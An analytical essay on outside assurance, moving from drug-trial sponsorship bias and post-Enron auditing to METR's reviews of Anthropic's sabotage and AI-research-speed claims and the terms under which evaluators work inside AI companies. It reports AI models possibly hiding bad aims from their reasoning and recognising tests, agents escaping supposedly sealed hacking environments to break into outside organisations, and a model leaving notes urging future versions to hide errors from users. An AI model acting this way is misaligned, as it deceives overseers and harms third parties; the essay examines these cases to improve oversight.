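*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that psychiatric drugs appeared substantially more effective when their own manufacturers paid for the trial. To allow for the possibility that companies simply fund trials of drugs that are likely to succeed, it compared trials in which different sponsors had tested the same drugs against the same rivals. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of three others. With only three trials in the second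 group, a split at least that favourable to the sponsor would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Oostrom's wider analysis, which began with 509 trials, is much more convincing.

Oostrom found that selective publication was an important part of the gap, and that differences in the trials' recorded characteristics didn't explain it. The published record would therefore have misled doctors even if every trial had been honest. The same could happen if a developer commissioned outside tests from several careful organisations and published only the reassuring ones. Oostrom thinks registering trials in advance may help, which fits the drop in successes among heart trials after registration began.

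### Auditing after Enron

Financial auditors have a professional duty to resist such pressures. The international auditing standard ISA 200 defines professional scepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. Auditors need not presume that managers are dishonest, but they must get persuasive evidence even if they believe the managers are honest.

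This rule is close to institutional scepticism, since the auditor must do the work whether or not anything seems wrong. But it governs the auditor's attitude, and the experiments suggest that people are poor judges of their own impartiality.

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts from investors, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work, so an auditor who upset the managers could have lost more than the audit fee. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which relied less on auditors' attitudes:

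- *Other services.* Auditors may no longer do certain other work for companies they audit, such as keeping the books, designing financial computer systems or valuing assets. They can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves.
- *Rotation.* The partner in charge must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had supported making companies change firms too, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't require it. The European Union now does, usually after ten years.
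- *Inspection.* A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It gets its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms don't pay for their own inspections.

The act also transferred the power to hire and dismiss the auditor from managers to the audit committee. The company still chooses and pays, though the people choosing are less involved in preparing the accounts. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that the act would leave unconscious bias in place. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, they expected little from penalties or stricter accounting standards, because even a little ambiguity is enough to bias people's judgement. They also warned that making auditors disclose their conflicts of interest could make the bias worse.

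### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits and review the files. The most widely quoted result is the share of these audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor approved the accounts, or the company's controls over its financial reporting, without enough evidence. For the Big Four, the rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rate was 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC, 13% at KPMG, and about a third at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

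The results are worse elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023. For audits of brokerage firms, Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports 66% for 2025.

An auditor can approve accurate accounts on weak evidence, so these figures don't mean that a fifth or two-thirds of the accounts were false. Similarly, Anthropic could be right about Claude Opus 4.6 even though METR considered its argument inadequate. The Center for Audit Quality represents the audit industry, but its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* rightly adds that inspectors concentrate on risky areas, so their sample may not represent a firm's audits as a whole.

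The inspectors' standards may also change. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that, if nothing had changed, the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 would have occurred by chance only once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but offered no explanation for this one.

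Meanwhile the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget, by 9% according to Canadian Accountant, and reduced its staff by about 5%. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and can privately challenge its findings, first before the board and then before the SEC. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings from the reports, but calls this speculation. The firms may instead have improved, or the inspectors may have picked different audits. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges secret.

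An inspectorate therefore needs protection from the people it inspects and from whoever appoints its leaders. The published rate would be more informative if the PCAOB also reported how many draft findings it dropped each year.

### Is auditing a ritual?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, has a more basic objection. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management, although nobody could say how much assurance it provided. Successful audits have no visible result, and when an audit fails, the scandal leads people to demand more auditing and they rarely ask whether auditing works. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", which comfort the public without necessarily checking very much.

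He explained how this could happen even if everyone is conscientious. A large organisation is too complicated to inspect directly, so auditors check its internal controls and paperwork. The organisation then learns to produce the paperwork auditors look for. Sometimes that paperwork comes to have little to do with the real work, as with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. In other cases staff change the real work to suit the audit and neglect whatever is hard to document.

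Gujarat's old system fits this description closely. The regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them only cursorily, but it continued to collect them. Industry went to court to have the requirement scrapped, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports, but the court refused.

Some accounting scholars replied that Power had grouped very different activities together, including inspections, league tables and performance targets, and had offered little evidence about what auditors do in practice. Experiments provide a better reply. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes a trial with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. In some villages the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate their real cost. The estimated share of spending that had gone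 missing was about eight percentage points lower in the villages where an audit was certain.

Power's critics are right that audits can work. The Gujarat experiment shows that the same audit firms can perform a ritual at one plant and a real check at another. But in both experiments, the researchers found this out by taking their own measurements of the pollution or the road. Without those measurements, a reader of the audit reports would have had trouble telling a ritual from a real check. Power's objection applies especially to an AI compliance review that covers only procedure, because the reviewer never tests the model.

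### What would work with few assessors?

Some of these remedies are harder to copy for frontier AI because only a handful of organisations can currently assess a model's most dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Fit with a small field |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else assigns the assessor | Part of the Gujarat package | Fair |
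| A common pool pays a fixed fee | Part of the Gujarat package | Good |
| A second team repeats some of the work | Part of the Gujarat package, with tentative signs of an effect of its own | Good, for a sample |
| Assessors earn more for accuracy | Reports in Gujarat changed when the bonus began | Poor for rare dangers |
| Clients must change assessors regularly | Weak, since Gujarat's old system had this rule | Poor |
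| A public register lists every assessment | Drug trials | Good |

Random assignment doesn't require many assessors. If four organisations were qualified to test a claim, choosing among them at random would still stop a developer from rewarding a lenient one with the next job. If only one were qualified, random assignment would be impossible, but the developer also couldn't look for a more lenient assessor. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market may have stronger reasons to protect their reputations. But they note that a few large firms have dominated American auditing, and audit quality has not been reliably high.

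An assessor may need weeks to understand a developer's systems, so frequent rotation would waste scarce knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. A public body could appoint an AI assessor for a single term of, say, three years, during which the developer could not dismiss it. The assessor would then have time to learn the systems and no reason to hope for reappointment.

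Repeating a sample of the work is also practical, since checking a fifth of it takes roughly a fifth of the effort. If each result has a one in five chance of being checked, an assessor who gets ten results wrong has an 89% chance that a second team will check at least one of them. This works for a test score or a reported attack, which the second team can reproduce. It works less well for an overall judgement of risk, where two careful teams may disagree and neither can show that the other is wrong. Accuracy bonuses have the same limitation, because a bonus for correctly predicting whether a catastrophe will happen could not be paid until the outcome was known.

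A common pool would need a levy on developers, like the one that funds the PCAOB, and somebody to set the fees. It would do little good if developers could still choose whom the pool paid. A public register is simpler. Developers would record each outside assessment when they commissioned it, along with the claim being tested. If a developer registered five assessments and published three, readers would know to ask about the other two.

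## What have outside reviewers found inside AI companies?

METR has the fullest public record of any outside reviewer working inside AI companies, and most of that record concerns Anthropic. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It therefore has no fee to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, but it needs a company's invitation to see confidential evidence.

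### Two arguments about sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic argued in its pilot risk report that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The company considered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or distorting a government's decisions. It relied mainly on three claims about Opus 4: that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

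METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 28 October 2025, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. METR read a draft of Anthropic's report, asked for further evidence, interviewed key employees, and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory act on bad aims "instinctively", without spelling them out in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this, though it considered such behaviour unlikely in so limited a model.

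An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor, including a few new ones. Between the two, Anthropic revised its report to address some objections and answered others in conversation. At METR's suggestion, it also added a little about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which readers needed in order to see why one argument could cover both. Someone who read only the final review would underestimate how much METR had objected and how much Anthropic had changed.

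Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the company to update the public version to match the second. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* contains two major objections to the evidence.

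METR thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests, so its good behaviour in them was weak evidence about its aims. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the assessment.

METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a small survey of employees. METR would have liked the company to make testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. METR also admitted that it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

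METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, an opportunity that outsiders with only the published report did not have. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment. Anthropic disclosed privately that an automated check of its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had reviewed those tasks manually, which removed much of METR's doubt. The company also admitted that one experiment had faults, which had probably exaggerated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments.

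### Four companies at once

Both of these reviews began with a particular model, but a company may be using a more capable one that it hasn't released. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR was particularly concerned with loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

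Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot covering the AI agents they used in-house between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know how likely agents were to run without the company's knowledge or permission (a "rogue deployment"). According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

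A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, examining the software the company uses to monitor its agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that models of the time would have found it very hard to disable or fool the monitoring. Such conclusions go out of date quickly. METR published the pilot on 19 May, two months after the period it covered, and the companies had newer models by then.

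### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Reviewers may examine parts of the same document in very different depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part of the August 2026 risk report on the danger that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. They had only the company's internal version of the report to work from, and called their review relatively lightweight. For the part on automated research, METR examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October.

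METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI development, because a dramatic speed-up could cause dangerous abilities to appear with little warning. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, its own surveys and forecasts, and records of how much code its staff and their AI agents were producing. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

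*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements and would have had trouble detecting a mistake in them. It could have repeated a sample of the tests, much as engineers in Gujarat went back to the factories and measured the pollution again.

METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed. The reviewers had not expected a large acceleration. Progress in AI usually gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so a company has to keep adding computing power and people just to maintain its pace. Because the result was unexpected, it is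 less likely that the reviewers simply found what they were looking for.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had risen on this index about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Such an index has no natural unit, so its builders must assume how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

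The estimate also depends on the earlier rate. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier years were unusually slow and a normal rate would have been 13 points, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low. It also thought it could be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

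METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to the use of AI, though this estimate was subjective and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident about this.

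### What a twelvefold gain would mean

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they reported being about 12 times as productive on average with the best internal model in October. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

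Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, outsiders could infer little from it about how fast the company improves its models unless they also knew how much of the time went on waiting for training runs. If staff work and waiting each took half the time, doing the staff work 12 times as fast would cut the total to 54% of what it was, so the company would improve its models 1.85 times as fast. If staff work took only a tenth of the time, the same gain would make the company about 10% faster, and if it took nine-tenths, almost six times as fast.

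And there are good reasons to doubt the figure. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, and doing them faster doesn't add much value.

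Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim meant that AI helped the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The piece considers this very unlikely. Given that doubt, a claim of a twelvefold gain a few months later needs far better evidence than an informal emoji poll.

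Records of work are harder to exaggerate than opinions, but they can still be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day as a few years earlier, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed about what the figure implied.

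### Had the July models crossed the threshold?

Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly due in part to automation. An estimate of "around twice as fast" is almost exactly at that threshold. METR thought the company's models of 15 July might already have crossed it, even though the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Over the autumn, the company and METR published several estimates of the speed-up:

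| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Significant, but less than 2 |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, and plausibly above |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2 |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the later ones. METR's result from the test index was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and then continued at the old rate. That argument is hard to sustain when the unreleased models are included.

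In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

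If an estimate is just below 2 and is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is nearly an even chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high, so it would have put the chance lower, but nobody could have guessed from the public wording that the company considered a value above 2 plausible at all. That wording stated the central estimate accurately but left out the uncertainty, which readers needed to know because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR and Anthropic's own analysts seem to have disagreed very little, yet readers had to wait twelve weeks for METR to tell them what Anthropic had already written down.

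"Twice as fast" can also refer to two different comparisons. In August, Anthropic compared research that uses AI with the same research without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the speed of progress in October 2026 with its speed before October 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though progress was twice as fast as before. Since July, the threshold has depended on the actual speed of progress, so METR's comparison is more relevant.

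Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further than the published review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed", based on her reading of the assessment and the policy.

Anthropic did not dispute METR's main findings. On the day they were published, Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position under its safety policy.

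Five days later, Anthropic settled the second point by declaring in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened the declaration, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. Anthropic had privately considered it plausible since August that it was past a factor of 2, and a company has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

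### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before the public version came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where something important was missing. The missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress, so readers can see that METR found no serious obstacles, but can't see which ones it considered or how it ruled them out.

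McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what caused the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument, and it is hard to see how to publish such an explanation without helping competitors. It also means that as reviewers learn more about how AI speeds up research, the public will probably see a smaller share of what they find.

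In 2025 Anthropic made small redactions to its pilot report, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance. For Opus 4.6 the company removed five passages, and METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one of them with little downside. In these earlier reviews, the reviewers mostly assessed arguments that the public could also read. In the autumn of 2026 METR saw far more, but published a smaller share of what had persuaded it.

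Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were also very unsure how to combine the evidence, so another careful team might have read the same 100 pages and settled on 1.5 or 2.5.

It's unclear whether Anthropic was hoping for a high or low figure for how fast its models were improving. Its chief executive had just called for a slowdown, so it was embarrassing for the company to be speeding up. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. Outsiders therefore can't use the company's willingness to publish the conclusion as evidence that the conclusion is right.

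### The failures that reviewers didn't find

In 2026, at least two developers tested models' hacking skills in environments that they wrongly believed were sealed off from other people's computers.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the intruders had probably been its own agents, which were taking part in a hacking test. METR, one of the outside organisations that investigated, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

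In the other case, Anthropic itself disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. The company had taken up to three months to tell the public.

Outside reviewers had caught neither problem in advance, partly because of timing. METR's four-company pilot covered a period that ended in March, and its May review was about automated research. But reviewers of a safety argument can also easily miss this kind of problem. When they read that a model behaved well in a sealed environment, they will naturally ask whether the good behaviour is convincing, and may assume that the environment was sealed.

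The missing filters on contractors' chats were a similar mistake about a barrier. In all three cases, somebody could have found the fault by testing the barrier, without any theory about the model's aims. The developer's belief was also definitely false each time, which is rare in this field. These cases are the best available test of whether invited reviewers find sincere mistakes, and the reviewers found none of them. That is a poor result, but it would be unfair to blame METR, because nobody seems to have asked it to look.

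### How much can a few reviews prove?

Four of METR's reviews contain a verdict on a specific claim by Anthropic that a risk was low or very low.

| Claim | METR's verdict | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed, with some doubts about the reasoning | Five months after Opus 4's release |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but thought several supporting claims were weak | Five weeks after release |
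| Automated research with Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but not on the strength of Anthropic's report | Three months after release |
| Automated research with the models of mid-July 2026 | Agreed, but thought the threshold might already have been crossed | Sixteen weeks after 15 July |

In public, METR has objected to things such as Anthropic's evidence, the company's reasoning and where it stands relative to its own threshold, but has never said that Anthropic was wrong about the size of a risk. METR's objections have become more serious since 2025. We would expect this pattern if the risks really were low but increasingly hard to rule out. We would also expect it if METR shared some of Anthropic's assumptions, or if reviewers hesitated to call a risk high when nothing had gone wrong in months of public use.

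Four agreements are too few to tell these explanations apart. A reviewer who would reject half of all such claims would still have a 6% chance of agreeing with four in a row. At 95% confidence, four agreements rule out only rejection rates above about 53%. That calculation also assumes the reviews were independent, but all four involved the same reviewer and the same company, and two were about the same model.

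The reviews were also late. By the time METR published its opinion of the models Anthropic had in mid-July, Anthropic had finished training at least two more. If METR was right about the speed of progress, AI advanced about as much in the 16 weeks between mid-July and publication as it had in 32 weeks a year or two earlier. A delay that was tolerable for Opus 4 could soon mean that reviewers describe models a company has stopped using.

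Finally, Anthropic invited METR each time. A company that secretly doubted its own safety claim would be less likely to do this, so voluntary reviews probably include too few dishonest claims. They may represent sincere mistakes better, because a company that is wrongly confident has no reason to keep reviewers out. But a company that invites critics is probably also more careful in other ways, and Anthropic's results provide little information about a developer that has never let a reviewer see its evidence.

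## On what terms do outside reviewers work at AI companies now?

METR could check Anthropic's claims only because Anthropic gave it access, and the terms of access limit what a reviewer can find and what the public learns of it. The most important terms are who selects the assessor, who pays, what the assessor may see and publish, and what protects the assessor and the employees who talk to it. Anthropic and OpenAI changed many of these terms in autumn 2026, after their chief executives promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

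### What would good terms look like?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. Suppose a developer claims that every request to its model passes through a filter. An auditor at the lowest level might read the engineers' description of the system and send some test requests. With more access, the auditor could compare the description with internal logs and ask the engineers about any discrepancies. The highest level requires ruling out deception, so the auditor would also have to consider that the logs might be forged, and would need measurements that the company couldn't tamper with.

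Sincere mistakes are easier to catch than deception because nobody is forging anything. An auditor entitled to check Anthropic's own records would presumably have found that contractors' chats were bypassing its filters, if the auditor had thought to look. Outside auditors can therefore find such mistakes long before a developer reaches the highest level.

The levels tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves, but a company also needs to know what to put in an assessor's contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets five conditions:

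1. *Independence.* AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. Its payment and other rewards must not depend on what it finds, and it keeps full editorial control.
2. *Several viewpoints.* A company should embed more than one organisation and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. *Openness.* Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings and the terms they work under, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
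4. *Protection.* A company should not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding should be secure even then.
5. *Access.* Evaluators should get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data can stay closed to them.

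The letter cites AEF-1, a standard for the terms of outside evaluations, as an example of how to write such conditions down. Early adopters of the standard include the research laboratory Transluce, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and METR, which used it in its pilot with four companies. With a common standard, a small nonprofit doesn't have to negotiate every clause from scratch with a much larger company, and readers can ask whether an assessment met the standard.

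More than 200 scientists and researchers had signed the letter by October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Other signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work and influence if companies accepted the conditions, but they also know best what obstacles evaluators face.

The letter lets companies choose their own evaluators, although random assignment was one of the changes that together made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. It also asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but does not ask the same for employees who talk to them. About two weeks after the letter, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they were dismissed because of their contact with outside organisations.

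Apollo Research agrees with the developer on a list of specific claims, then looks for evidence that would verify or falsify each one. One of the four claims in its current work at OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developer. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the materials Apollo will get for testing the claims include code, datasets, training records that show the model's reasoning and rewards where available, and saved versions of models to question.

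OpenAI had already found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. If the records showed that attempts containing such notes earned higher rewards than attempts without them, Apollo would have strong evidence against the claim. If Apollo found no such pattern, readers would need to know how many records it had searched and whether the search would have detected a cleverly worded note.

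This approach makes it hard for a developer to offer only vague reassurance, and the assessor knows what evidence to ask for. But nobody tests a claim that isn't on the list. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly believed that certain test environments were sealed, and none of Apollo's four claims covers that. Developers also need assessors who can investigate anything that looks odd.

### From approval to redaction

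OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts the company was using at the time. Under one contract, assessors could publish research based on their work only if it was non-commercial, revealed no confidential information without permission, and had OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of any unreleased model and the terms of the contract itself. An assessor who found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model therefore needed permission to describe it.

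OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and named METR's report on GPT-5 as one it had reviewed this way. OpenAI may never have blocked a report for being unfavourable, but readers can't be sure that published reports are typical if developers can block them. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 assessments and find serious problems in 30, and developers block 20 of those 30 reports. Readers then see 80 reports, ten of them unfavourable, and conclude that one assessment in eight finds serious problems.

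METR has since obtained better terms, though not at every company at once. When it investigated the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters. The researchers said the main findings remained. Even so, a company that can change a report's emphasis can influence what busy readers take from it.

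In September Amodei called for evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

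On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A day later Anthropic announced an agreement under which it can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can still require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

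Redaction does less damage than a veto because readers still get the conclusion and can learn that something is missing. But it can leave them with little more than that, as it did in November, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

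Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives outside evaluators information it doesn't publish. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some information relevant to its safety work is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. The evaluators review this information and publish reasoned conclusions, with what evidence they can. Readers can rely on those conclusions only as far as they trust the evaluators, so it matters a great deal that Anthropic chooses them.

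Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for a government, though, and a bank can't replace them with more agreeable ones. Anthropic doesn't pay METR a fee, but it could still decline to renew METR's access.

METR is so far the only evaluator at the top of a three-level system that Anthropic is developing.

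| Level | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More of the company's information | Its findings, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public |
| Third | Roughly what a risk assessment employee sees | Much the same as at the second level |

SecureBio is on the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. The company says it keeps approval rights with new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. That is understandable, since newcomers are more likely to misread a result or reveal something by accident.

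A new evaluator writes its first report knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether the evaluator gets promoted. The open letter's first condition rules out rewards that depend on findings. Anthropic has not said that promotion depends on them, but an evaluator can't be sure that a harsh report won't hurt its chances. Anthropic could remove this doubt by announcing its criteria for promotion in advance, such as keeping confidential material secure and making no serious factual errors.

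Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, is harder to defend because Accenture was already a business partner. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include testing models and trying to break their safeguards.

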